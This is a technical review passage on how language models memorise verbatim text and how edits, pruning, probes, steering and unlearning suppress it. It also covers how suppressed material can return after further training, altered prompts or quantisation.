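In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave CrispEdit a harder test, using it to train Llama-2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples instead of a few thousand facts. The model's TriviaQA score fell from 64.4% to 51.0%, and its score on NQ-Open, another test of factual recall, fell from 26.6% to 19.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered them further, to 44.9% and 15.2%. A much smaller model, Gemma-3-1B, lost less than two points on each test with CrispEdit.

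The losses in Llama-2 resemble the closed-book losses after the K-FAC edit, as expected if flat directions hold many seldom-used facts. But the update may not have stayed in those directions. CrispEdit restricts the gradient, and the Adam optimiser then rescales it unevenly, which can push the update back into high-curvature directions. Xiao and colleagues restrict the weight change itself. They also exclude directions that combine a common input pattern with a seldom-used output, or the reverse. With their method, TriviaQA fell only to 58.7% and NQ-Open to 24.5%, while the model learned the mathematics almost as well. Much of the damage in the CrispEdit run therefore probably came from directions that were not flat enough.

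Xiao and colleagues also ran a control that is missing from the work on the K-FAC edit. They trained a model to forget facts about invented authors by changing its weights only along flat directions, then repeated this with equal numbers of steep or randomly chosen directions. The flat directions allowed more complete forgetting. At the highest learning rate, using steep or random directions also damaged what the model was meant to keep, while using flat ones did not. The advantage therefore comes from low curvature, not merely from limiting how many directions can change. But the targets were facts rather than memorised passages, so the control supports a link between flat directions and specialised knowledge in general.

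## Do memorised passages have a common signature in the model's activations?

Memorised passages share some patterns in a model's activations, but the evidence doesn't yet show that these patterns are a signature of memorisation. A simple probe can identify memorised passages it wasn't trained on, and attention is more concentrated while a model recites. Both effects could occur because memorised text is unusually predictable, or because researchers have mostly tested licences, code and web boilerplate. The model also seems able to recite without much of the pattern that the probe detects.

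Memorised passages could all rely on low-curvature weights without sharing a pattern in their activations, so a shared pattern needs separate evidence.

### Testing a probe on an unseen passage

A probe that separates the MIT License from a paraphrase is weak evidence of a common signature, because it may have learned only to recognise the words. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, therefore tested each probe on a passage left out of its training. For Pythia-70M, the smallest of the existing models they tested, they used eight texts: four software licences, two stock lines of Python code, a Creative Commons notice and the "Lorem ipsum" filler text. They paired each text with a paraphrase of similar length and style that the model had not memorised. The paraphrase of the MIT License begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions".

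They placed each text after 24 different neutral openings and recorded the residual stream at the text's last token. At every layer, they trained a probe to separate seven of the memorised texts from their paraphrases and tested it on the eighth text and its paraphrase, leaving out each text in turn.

The probe might succeed only because any two versions of a text are easy to tell apart. To allow for this, Rupa and Andy wrote a second paraphrase of each text and trained another probe to separate the two paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised. Their measure is the difference in accuracy on left-out texts,

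$$g = A_{\text{memorised vs paraphrase}} - A_{\text{paraphrase vs paraphrase}},$$

averaged over the layers. In Pythia-70M, the first accuracy averaged about 85% and the second about 51%, which gives a gap of roughly 0.35.

| Model | Memorised texts | Average gap | Largest gap at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | +0.347 | +0.537 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | +0.191 | +0.449 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | +0.297 | +0.471 |

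The gap was also about the same size in four Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion weights, at +0.27 to +0.33. In GPT-2 Medium, the probe worked on kinds of text missing from its training set. At its best layer, it correctly classified the pool's only piece of code, only web notice and only filler text, each time after training on the other six texts. A common signature should transfer between kinds of text in this way, including between licences and psalms, but the evidence here comes from only one text of each kind.

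The 24 openings don't make the sample much larger, because they only produce variants of the same few texts. When Rupa and Andy repeated the GPT-2 Medium analysis with a different text removed each time, the gap ranged from +0.095 to +0.250.

### Thirty passages from the Pile

A text entered these small pools if the model gave it a high enough average probability. For Pythia-70M, the threshold was a mean log probability of −2 per token, or a geometric mean probability of about 14%. This threshold is a much weaker requirement than exact recital, even though a text's opening words are hard for any model to predict and pull the average down. Meeting it also doesn't establish that the text was in the training data.

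To deal with the second problem, Rupa and Andy built a pool from the Pile, which they knew Pythia had trained on. They sampled 4,000 documents and ranked them by how many tokens the model predicted correctly, given the true text before each one. The top 30 became the memorised pool, averaging 98.0% of tokens correct. The controls came from the same parts of the Pile but from the bottom of the ranking, with 35.3% correct. The gap reached +0.413 at the third layer, and no single passage accounted for it. At that layer, the probe classified 96.5% of left-out texts correctly.

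This pool is larger but no more varied, because 28 of the 30 passages are files from GitHub. The check against the Pile also doesn't separate memorised text from text the model never saw. The controls are in the Pile too, so the model trained on both groups, and they differ in how well it predicts them. A probe that recognised highly predictable code would tell the two groups apart just as well.

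### What else the probe could be detecting

Rupa and Andy also ran the test on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights, which cannot have memorised anything. Its average gap was +0.188, compared with +0.323 for the trained model on the same seven texts. Even an untrained network turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn which words are more common in the originals than in the paraphrases.

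Subtracting the paraphrase comparison was supposed to remove such effects, but it can't if the original differs from both paraphrases in the same way. The MIT License grants permission, but its first paraphrase denies it, and its second begins "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently". If the paraphrases of the other licences also refuse permission where the originals grant it, the probe could learn to distinguish texts that grant permission from texts that refuse it.

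Training changes where the gap appears. In the untrained network it was largest at the first layer and had disappeared by the sixth and last. In the trained network it reached +0.643 at the fourth layer and was still +0.241 at the last. The words alone therefore can't explain the result in the deeper layers, on which Rupa and Andy base their claims. But training also teaches a model to recognise meaning, genre and awkward phrasing, all of which could distinguish a real licence from an invented one.

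The other controls gave mixed results. Of 19 legal passages that GPT-2 Medium had not memorised, the probe labelled only 14.9% as memorised, so it wasn't just detecting legal language. But in Pythia-70M, accuracy fell to between 59% and 73% when the memorised and control texts had the same prefix and similar vocabulary. This is better than chance, but suggests that much of the original accuracy depended on the words.

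The most direct evidence against a general signature comes from text memorised during fine-tuning. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a new string until it predicted the string almost perfectly. The probe they had trained on licences and boilerplate did no better than chance on this string at nearly every layer. They then added five new strings at once, but these had no detectable signature in common either. Rupa and Andy conclude that fine-tuning and original training leave different traces in the activations. The probe's failure could also mean that it had learned to recognise boilerplate rather than memorisation.

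### Removing the direction without stopping the recital

A probe shows that some information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test this, Rupa and Andy removed the direction that the probe relies on. If $h$ is the residual stream and $\hat w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, they replaced $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w,$$

which has no component along $\hat w$ but is otherwise the same.

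They removed the direction in Pythia-70M at the fourth layer, where the gap was largest. The gap fell from +0.643 to +0.161, yet they report that the model went on reciting the texts. Its log probability per token fell by 0.053 to 0.116 on the seven memorised texts and by 0.025 on other text. If the direction had been driving recital, removing it should have impaired recital far more. This is the best evidence that the model doesn't need the pattern to recite.

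Rupa and Andy's per-token measure makes the damage look smaller than it might be over a whole passage. A loss of 0.116 per token lowers each token's probability by about 11%, but it lowers the probability of sampling an entire 48-token suffix by a factor of about 260. Greedy decoding could still produce the same words, since the correct token only has to remain the most likely at each step. Counting exact recitals before and after would show whether it does, but Rupa and Andy don't give those counts.

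The experiment also removed only one direction at one layer. Some of the gap remained at that layer, and more of it had returned by the sixth, so later layers must rebuild the pattern from information elsewhere in the residual stream. Rupa and Andy had to remove four directions in each of three layers to bring the probe's accuracy close to chance. They report that removing all of these hardly changed the model's scores on five general benchmarks, but they don't say how it affected the model's recitation of memorised passages.

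### Unlearned texts that the probe still recognises

If the model doesn't need the pattern to recite a passage, a method that stops it reciting may leave the pattern in place. Rupa and Andy tested this with four unlearning methods on Pythia-70M. Besides gradient ascent and NPO, they used representation misdirection (RMU), which disrupts the model's activations on the forget set, and refusal tuning (IDK), which trains the model to say it doesn't know. The last row of the table shows their own method, probe-geometry alignment (PGA).

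| Method | Fall in log probability per memorised token | Perplexity on other text | Probe accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191.1 | 92.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 10,198.5 | 92.9% |
| NPO | 18.99 | 491.1 | 92.9% |
| RMU | 0.02 | 285.3 | 85.7% |
| IDK | 1.05 | 240.6 | 92.9% |
| PGA | 3.25 | 215.5 | 100% |

None of the methods lowered the probe's accuracy by much. But these percentages match 12, 13 or 14 correct answers out of 14, which is what seven memorised texts and seven paraphrases would give. With so few texts, even probes trained on shuffled labels reached 92.9% at their best layer about one time in twenty. The model in the gradient ascent row was too damaged to predict ordinary text, yet the probe still classified 13 of the 14 texts correctly, so the probe's accuracy has little to do with whether the model can recite them.

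Rupa and Andy ran a more informative experiment on a tiny transformer of about 810,000 weights, which they trained to memorise continuations for nine prefixes. They trained a second network, the teacher, on the same prefixes with random continuations that changed every time, so it had nothing fixed to memorise. They then trained the first network to imitate the teacher's output. Its probability of producing a memorised continuation fell from about 98% to below 0.01%, but a probe could still pick out the nine prefixes with 92.2% accuracy, compared with at most 66.1% on the teacher.

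This shows that a network can behave like one that never memorised a text and still have different activations. The difference may be an unused remnant of memorisation, because imitation only changes weights that affect the output. In another test on the tiny transformer, Rupa and Andy altered only the outputs of the three attention heads that mattered most for recital. This almost eliminated recital but left the probe's accuracy at 83% or higher. Parts of the network that don't produce the text apparently carry the pattern too.

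### Training against the probe

PGA tries to remove the pattern itself. It trains the model so that each memorised text $m_i$ and its paraphrase $c_i$ have the same value along the probe's direction, and otherwise leaves the activations free. In outline, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\,\operatorname*{mean}_{i,\,d}\;\bigl(\hat w_d\cdot h_d(m_i) - \hat w_d\cdot h_d(c_i)\bigr)^2,$$

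where the mean covers every pair $i$ and every aligned layer $d$, $\lambda$ sets how much the alignment counts, and $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ penalises worse predictions on ordinary text. The best direction shifts as the weights change, so Rupa and Andy fit a new probe every 25 steps.

PGA reduced recall of the memorised texts more than refusal tuning did and damaged ordinary text less. For each unit of log probability that ordinary text lost, PGA removed 59.4 units from memorised text. A version that made the whole activation vectors match, instead of just their values along the probe's direction, removed only 9.0 units at its best setting. With a different sample of ordinary text, PGA's ratio was 26.9. In Mistral-7B, it was only 3.6, and the edit roughly doubled perplexity.

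Training against the direction reduced recall substantially, which is hard to reconcile with the projection experiment, where removing the direction hardly affected recall. PGA acted on all six layers, so the model had less opportunity to rebuild the pattern. It also changed the weights, which could suppress the texts in ways that have little to do with the direction. Rupa and Andy measured recall only on the memorised pool, so they don't show whether PGA would make the model forget a memorised passage that wasn't used in PGA training.

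### Why a failing probe can look like erasure

After PGA, a newly trained probe classified every left-out text wrongly at the last layer of Pythia-70M. A probe with no information would be right about half the time, so 0% accuracy doesn't show that the pattern was gone. Reversing the probe's answers gives a perfect score, which is why the table above lists PGA at 100%. Rupa and Andy recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy $a$ and $1-a$, and comparing it with the result for shuffled labels.

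They interpret the reversal as evidence that the pattern survived but changed sign. It could also be a side effect of leaving one text out. Suppose that, after alignment, three memorised texts differ from their paraphrases by 1, 1 and −2 along some axis, so the average difference is zero. Leaving out the text at −2 gives the other two an average of 1, so the probe predicts the wrong sign for it. Leaving out a text at 1 gives the other two an average of −0.5, and the prediction is wrong again. The probe misclassifies all three texts even though they have no direction in common.

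In that case, reversing the answers would give a perfect score on these three texts but wouldn't help with other passages. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could test the reversed probe on memorised texts not used for alignment.

PGA aligned activations only at the last token, and the pattern remained elsewhere in the text. A probe that averaged activations over all tokens still reached 91% to 96% accuracy in the middle layers. Aligning these averages instead reduced a simple probe to about chance in those layers, but more flexible classifiers still reached up to 79%, and accuracy at the last layer was 93%.

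### Removing heads that ordinary text doesn't need

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, looked in the attention heads for features common to memorised passages. They removed heads that a model can do without on ordinary text, and compared attention on these and other passages before and after the removal.

Like BalancedSubnet, their method learns a set of on-off switches, but with one switch for each attention head instead of each weight. It minimises

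$$\max(0,\;L_{\text{pruned}}-L_{\text{original}}) + \lambda\sum_{l,h}\sigma(\alpha_{l,h}).$$

The first term is zero unless the pruned model predicts the text worse than the original. The second adds a small penalty for keeping a head on. Here $\alpha_{l,h}$ is the adjustable number that controls the switch for head $h$ in layer $l$. The training text was either WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The method did not use a list of memorised passages.

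The researchers tested recital with a prefix and a suffix of $k$ tokens each. For a control, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged five attempts. These are the results for $k = 32$ with heads chosen on WikiText-103:

| Model | Heads removed | Heads kept | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | Passages recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | None | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| GPT-2-XL | Chosen | 471 | 9.16 | 473 |
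| GPT-2-XL | Random | 471 | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | None | 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Chosen | 628 | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Random | 628 | 18.30 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | None | 1,024 | 6.90 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Chosen | 650 | 6.73 | 3,500 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Random | 650 | 17.20 | 4,751 |

After researchers removed 61% of its attention heads, GPT-2-XL recited 91.5% fewer memorised passages but became slightly better at predicting Wikipedia articles. When they used LAMBADA to choose which heads to remove, they removed fewer, and the model recited more passages. It kept 642 heads and recited 1,133 passages, with almost no change in its LAMBADA accuracy.

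The random control shows that the choice of heads matters a great deal for ordinary text, but much less for recital. In the Pythia models, random removal did far more damage to ordinary text and still left somewhat more recitals intact at $k=32$. At $k=50$ the two methods left similar numbers. So the heads that Wikipedia text can do without are not a special set of memorisation heads. Recital seems to need many heads of every sort, including ones that are redundant for other text. (The random results for GPT-2-XL are less reliable, because the paper gives identical recital counts for 471 and 642 heads.)

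This makes general damage an unlikely explanation if WikiText-103 is a fair test of ordinary text. But the researchers chose the heads using articles from the same collection, so the pruned model may have become more specialised in Wikipedia. The memorised passages came from the web and the Pile, which contain code, licences and many other kinds of text. Measuring perplexity on unmemorised passages from those sources would show whether removing the heads impairs only the recital of memorised text or the prediction of any text unlike Wikipedia.

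### Peaked attention, agreement and wide margins

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro compared GPT-2-XL and Pythia-2.8B on memorised passages and on an equal number of passages that the models failed to reproduce. They measured how widely a head spreads its attention using entropy,

$$H = -\sum_j A_j\log A_j,$$

where $A_j$ is the share of attention that goes to position $j$. Entropy is zero if all the attention goes to one position and higher if it is spread out. It was slightly lower on memorised passages in both models. The difference was clearer when they counted how often a head put more than 95% of its attention on one position. This happened 1.40 times as often on memorised passages in Pythia-2.8B and 1.76 times as often in GPT-2-XL.

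Heads with such sharp attention peaks were also more likely to focus on the same position when the passage was memorised. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that many heads together steer the model towards the memorised continuation, and that removing some of them weakens this common signal. Their measure doesn't identify the shared position, though. If it is often the first token of the text, the heads might not be retrieving anything.

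The largest difference was in the logit margin, which is the score of the most probable next token minus the score of the runner-up. In Pythia-2.8B, the average margin was 8.79 on memorised passages and 2.01 on others. Raising $e$ to the power of the margin gives the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. At these averages, the top token was over 6,000 times as probable as the runner-up in memorised passages, compared with about 7 times in other text. GPT-2-XL had similar margins of 7.68 and 2.02.

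Removing heads reduced these differences. The margin on memorised passages fell to 3.60 in Pythia-2.8B and 3.86 in GPT-2-XL, but changed little on other passages. The smaller margin could be how pruning stops recitation, since a narrower lead is easier to overturn. It could also be a result of the recitation stopping. The margin is an average over the tokens the model generated, and once a pruned model departs from the memorised text, it generates ordinary text with ordinary margins. Agreement between heads may also have fallen partly because fewer heads remained.

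### Memorised or just predictable?

A model that can reproduce 32 tokens exactly is usually confident about them, whether or not it has memorised them. Given the prompt "181 182 183", the model should continue the count with wide margins and sharply focused attention even if it never saw that list in training. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro compare memorised passages with ones the model failed to predict, so their results can't separate memorisation from predictability. They acknowledge this and leave a comparison with equally predictable text to future work. The Pile experiment by Rupa and Andy has the same weakness, since it compares passages with 98% of tokens predicted correctly to passages with 35%.

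Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, separate the two by comparing the model with a reference model that has seen less of the text. Their signal for the token $x_t$ is

$$\omega_t = \log p_{\text{model}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

Suppose the training data contains "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models would predict "is" after "phone number", so $\omega_t$ is close to zero for that token even if the model gives it a very high probability. Only a model trained on the sentence would predict these digits, so $\omega_t$ is large for them.

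One test of the signal, $\omega_t$, used text planted in the training data of one model but not in that of an otherwise matching model. Comparing the two showed which tokens the first model predicted better because it had seen them. Pythia-2.8B was also used to predict which tokens Pythia-6.9B had gained most on through such exposure. Given a token that gained a lot and one that didn't, $\omega_t$ ranks the first higher 95% of the time. The model's confidence does so only 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

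In a smaller test, with each measure set to detect 90% of the text a model had seen, confidence wrongly flagged 16.5% of predictable unseen text, while $\omega_t$ flagged none. Confidence therefore helps somewhat to identify whole memorised passages, but it doesn't show which words the model predicts because it memorised them. Peaked attention and wide margins may well have the same problem, because both tend to accompany confident predictions.

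The signal depends on the reference model having seen less of the text than the model being tested. When Zhang and colleagues used a copy of the tested model with noise added to its weights as the reference, the signal separated seen from unseen passages little better than chance. Even with a good reference, a positive $\omega_t$ may only mean that the model has become better at the language or the task.

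Across twelve combinations of models and datasets, the 10% of tokens with the highest $\omega_t$ accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive signal. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that many words in a recited passage follow from ordinary grammar. However, $\omega_t$ is a difference between the outputs of two models, so it isn't a signature in a single model's activations.

### Steering away from recital

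Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. If memorised texts share a common direction, steering against it should disrupt the model's recitation of all of them. But a drop in recitation alone doesn't show that the direction is related to memorisation, because steering in almost any direction can cause one.

In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, for the opening lines of 40 well-known books while steering its activations along one feature at a time. They chose the features at random from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, such as references to San Francisco or expressions of positive sentiment. Strong steering reduced the overlap with the real openings at all three layers they tested.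 With the San Francisco feature, for example, the model opened *Harry Potter* on a chilly morning in that city. The researchers found no feature that was especially effective.

Steering also made the model's writing worse. Perplexity was 1.9 times as high on average, and steering early layers often produced incoherent text. A study that claims to have found a memorisation direction should therefore compare it with random directions of the same strength.

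### How to find a correction direction

Zhang and colleagues look for two directions. The first, $u$, detects when to intervene, and the second, $v$, determines how to change the activations. For the activation vector $h_t$ at position $t$, the correction is

$$\Delta h_t = -\beta\,(u^\top h_t)\,v,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. To choose the directions, they collect the tokens with a positive $\omega_t$ and compute $g_t$, the gradient of the average log probability of those tokens with respect to $h_t$. A small correction changes that average by approximately

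$$\sum_t g_t^\top \Delta h_t = -\beta\,u^\top M v,\qquad M=\sum_t h_t g_t^\top.$$

The best pair maximises $u^\top M v$, so $u$ responds strongly where moving against $v$ would most reduce the probability of the memorised tokens.

Without a further condition, the search could choose a $u$ that responds strongly to all text. The method therefore fixes the average squared response of $u$ on tokens where $\omega_t$ is zero or negative, and sets the length of $v$ to one. A singular value decomposition of the rescaled matrix $M$ then gives the best pair. While the model generates text, the method applies the correction only when the response $u^\top h_t$ exceeds a threshold, and it no longer needs the reference model. The Pythia experiments used a related version that decomposes the difference between the matrices for tokens with high and low signals.

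The experiments varied the tokens used to find these directions, but did not compare the directions with random ones. In a small mathematics model that recited 34.6% of its memorised sequences, directions from high-signal tokens reduced this to zero. Directions from randomly chosen tokens left 18.4%, and directions from low-signal tokens left 34.8%. In this model, at least, the reduction depended on which tokens were used.

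### Does steering work on unseen passages?

The closest thing to a test of a common direction is an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on 505 passages extracted from Pythia-2.8B. They found directions using 70% of the passages and tested them on the other 30%, with three random splits. When steered with these directions, the model reproduced 9.7% of the held-out passages exactly, and its perplexity on random text from the Pile was about 12% higher than without steering.

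The paper doesn't report how many of these passages the model reproduced without steering. In its other experiments on the same model, the model reproduced roughly half before steering, so steering probably reduced reproduction by a lot here too. Directions from one set of memorised passages therefore seem to reduce reproduction of others. But all the passages came from one pool, which may contain many similar texts.

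The direction $u$ isn't specific to memorised text either. In a related experiment, its response exceeded the threshold at least once in 96.9% of memorised passages, but also in 78.4% of ordinary ones. The model reproduced the first 20 tokens of 66.5% of memorised passages without steering and 14.2% with it, a drop to about 21% of the original share. Steering also changed 5.8% of all tokens in ordinary text from correct to incorrect. If tokens in memorised passages went wrong at least that often, at most about 30% of the 20-token reproductions would survive, so general damage could explain much of the drop. But the model predicts memorised tokens by wide margins, which should make them harder to disrupt. This suggests that steering affected them more than it would have affected ordinary text predicted with equal confidence.

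Requiring the response to exceed the threshold at two positions in a row made the correction more selective. The correction then occurred in 89.4% of memorised passages and 49.7% of ordinary ones, and the recital rate was 17.5%.

Steering was less effective on text the model had seen more often. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems mixed with 100 fictional customer records. With three copies of each record, strong steering reduced the share of records the model reproduced in full from 77% to 1%, but also cut accuracy on new mathematics problems from 61% to 22%. With eight copies, the steered model still reproduced 84% of the records. If one direction controlled all recitation, steering against it should also have stopped the model from reciting the most firmly memorised records, unless those records needed stronger steering.

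## Does the suppression last, and can recall of other texts rise instead of fall?

Suppression often doesn't last. A model that has stopped reciting a text can start again after a slight change to the prompt, harmless further training, or rounding of its weights. Recall of other texts can rise when developers retrain a model without some of its data or fine-tune it on unrelated books.

### Gone, or no longer recited

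A passage is gone from a model if the model behaves like one that never trained on it. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call this goal untraining. If $A(D)$ is a model trained on the data $D$, and $S$ is the forget set, perfect untraining gives a model indistinguishable from $A(D\setminus S)$, which trained on everything else. They reserve "unlearning" for the broader goal of removing a whole behaviour. The target for unlearning is $A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every example of the behaviour in the training data and $S$ only some of them.

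Both goals differ from stopping recital. If 500 copies of the MIT License were perfectly untrained, the model would still recite it, because the thousands of remaining copies are enough for it to memorise the text. A model may also stop reciting a passage and still differ from one that never saw it, as Rupa and Andy found when their probe detected memorised texts after unlearning.

During ordinary training, a model can stop reproducing a passage and later reproduce it again. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, followed passages that Pythia 1B and Amber 7B had apparently seen only once. They kept only passages that were hard to compress, which excludes simple patterns. At a series of checkpoints, they gave the model a 32-token prefix and counted the edits needed to turn the next 64 tokens it generated into the true text.

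The scores of individual passages went up and down, but the average didn't drift and the spread didn't grow. The model memorised passages about as often as it forgot them. Some passages that it could not reproduce at step 10,000 were reproducible again by step 19,000. Adding random noise to the weights could also restore recall of passages.

Duan and colleagues suggest that later training affects these memories like random noise and does not erase them. The same pattern could arise if the correct token and another token are almost equally probable at some point in the passage, because a tiny change to the weights then determines whether the model continues the memorised text.

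The claim that the model saw each passage only once is less secure. One printed example is a blog's disclaimer about product claims, and another looks like a stock reply from a chat channel for Ubuntu users. Both probably have near-copies elsewhere. The researchers screened out repeats of 30 or more tokens, but shorter ones would get through and could reinforce the memorisation between checkpoints. Such repeats can't explain the passages recovered by adding noise, because that involves no training.

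### Different prompts after the K-FAC edit

Merullo and colleagues repeated part of Huang and colleagues' stress test on their own edits, using prompts that covered a different span of the passage. The table shows the average number of tokens the edited model reproduced.

| Edit | Original prompt | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BalancedSubnet | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| K-FAC | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| SVD | 6.3 | 12.8 |

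They conclude that all three edits are more robust than the older methods, because altered prompts lengthened the match by only 5 to 7 tokens, compared with 16 for gradient ascent and 13 for sparse fine-tuning. But the matched length roughly doubled for every edit in the table, which is a larger proportional increase than for either older method. The comparison also leaves out neuron pruning, which went from 4 tokens to 14 in the original tests, about the same final length as the K-FAC edit. The older results came from GPT-Neo 125M, a much smaller model than either OLMo-2.

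Less memorised text can therefore be recovered after the edits than after gradient ascent, but how much still depends heavily on the prompt. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed memories completely. They expect memorised text to return after further training or other changes to the model, based on earlier research rather than a test of their own edit. They also suggest that an edited model may need more training to write normally again, and that this training might bring back some of the memorised text.

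### Harmless training can undo unlearning

Further training has restored text after other removal methods. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had models unlearn chosen material, then trained them briefly on harmless text that did not contain the answers. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, a language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average score fell to 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent, then rose to 6.2 after the extra training, close to the score before unlearning.

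Some of this recovery is just a return to readable prose. After gradient ascent, the model produced broken strings of words, which would score badly whatever its weights still stored. But readable prose alone would not score well, and the extra text did not contain the answers, so much of the content must still have been in the weights.

They also tested verbatim text. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, suppressed the excerpt, and then trained the model on machine-written facts about the main characters. Its continuations of 15 passages moved back towards the original wording, especially when the suppression method was gradient ascent or NPO. The score measures overlap, not exact recital. The model had also learned the excerpt in a short extra round of training, so text memorised during original training might behave differently.

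A toy experiment with lists of first names helps explain the mechanism. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then used unlearning to make both names unlikely. Next they trained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared. As "Anthony" became more probable, so did "Mark". After 17 steps, the model produced the pair in 100% of tests if the original lists had repeated it seven times, in 23% if three times, and never if only once.

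Unlearning had apparently suppressed the two names together without destroying the link between them. Training on less related text restored the pair less often, in 20% of tests with lists of female names and 9% with gibberish.

How easily unlearning could be reversed depended on the method and how heavily it was applied. In tests where the model had to supply a forgotten name or book title, further training recovered over 70% of the answers after light unlearning but fewer after heavier unlearning. After RMU, which disrupts the activations in a chosen layer, Hu and colleagues could easily restore correct answers to multiple-choice questions but could not get the model to complete sentences again.

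### Form matters more than topic

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that text on the same topic is best at bringing back forgotten material. In an earlier benchmark, closely related text worked best, but it also received more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues allowed equal numbers of steps and took the best result for each text, most of the advantage disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as descriptions of Harry did.

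Their main experiment used invented authors. They made a model forget ten of them, then trained it on one of two sets of questions. The first set asked for those ten authors' birthplaces, occupations and other details, and the second asked for the full names of other authors. When the model had been made to forget with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set never got it to give the forgotten names as answers again, even though the questions contained those names. Training on the second set did so within a few updates.

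This suggests that unlearning had mainly suppressed a kind of answer and that the names were still in the weights. Training the model to answer the same question with other names was enough to bring them back. Yoon and colleagues found that less came back when they rewrote the forget set in many sentence forms before unlearning.

Memorised passages may return in the same way if an edit only stops the model from continuing a text word for word. The K-FAC edit could be harder to reverse, because it deletes components instead of training the model to avoid an output. The model makes little use of those components on ordinary text, so training on such text should rebuild them slowly. However, the edit changes only three layers, and the others might learn to compensate.

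### Rounding away an edit

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model takes up less memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can restore knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed, even though it involves no training.

This probably happens because many unlearning methods change each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.418, and quantisation then rounds to the nearest 0.05. Both values become 0.40, so the edit disappears. BalancedSubnet should be less vulnerable, because it sets weights to exactly zero, which rounding doesn't change.

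### Removing some examples can expose others

The removal methods discussed so far mostly reduce recall of other texts or leave it unchanged. Deleting training data and retraining can have the opposite effect, as *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2022) showed in image classifiers. The researchers identified the training images most exposed to a privacy attack that tries to tell whether a given image was in the training data. When they deleted those images and retrained, images that had been safe became exposed.

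*Privacy Ripple Effects* (Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for personal data in language models. Removing some people's details from the training data can lead the model to memorise other people's, and adding details can have the same effect.

Triantafillou and colleagues give a definition that covers both directions. The cross-influence of example $i$ on example $j$ is

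$$\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_j)=y_j]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_j)=y_j],$$

where $y_j$ is the correct output for $x_j$, such as the suffix that belongs to a prefix. The value is positive if training on $i$ helps the model get $j$ right and negative if it hinders. The onion effect corresponds to negative cross-influence, with exposure to an attack taking the place of correct output.

Retraining a model without a set of texts measures the effect of untraining that set. BalancedSubnet also starts from a forget set, so untraining is the natural standard for it. By that standard, an edit aimed at licences should not affect recall of psalms, because a model trained without the licences would presumably still recite the psalms. If the goal is instead to unlearn recitation in general, losing the psalms is a success.

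The K-FAC edit aims to suppress verbatim recitation in general, but perfect success is hard to define. The edited model would have to be compared with one trained without any of the text that the original memorised. If the onion effect applies, that second model would memorise other passages instead. If those were removed too, the next model would memorise still others.

### Why retraining and editing can have opposite effects

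During retraining, the model keeps learning the texts that remain, whereas an edit changes the weights once, with no further training to readjust them. A standard approximation shows how this difference can reverse the effect on another passage.

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the loss on passages A and B. A small step of gradient ascent on A, of size $\eta$, moves the weights by $\eta g_A$. This changes the loss on B by about

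$$\Delta L_B^{\text{edit}} \approx \eta\, g_B^\top g_A.$$

Retraining without A moves the weights to a new minimum for the remaining texts. If the original training set had $n$ texts and the new minimum is close to the old one, the change is about

$$\Delta L_B^{\text{retrain}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_B^\top H^{-1} g_A,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss. The inverse $H^{-1}$ divides the effect along each direction by its curvature, so flat directions count for much more in retraining than in the edit.

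Suppose there are two directions, a steep one with curvature 1 and a flat one with curvature 0.01. If $g_A = (1, 0.2)$ and $g_B = (1, -0.2)$, the two passages' gradients have the same sign along the steep direction and opposite signs along the flat one. The edit changes the loss on B in proportion to $1 - 0.04 = 0.96$, so the model gets worse at B. Retraining changes it in proportion to $1 - 0.04/0.01 = -3$, so the model gets better at B.

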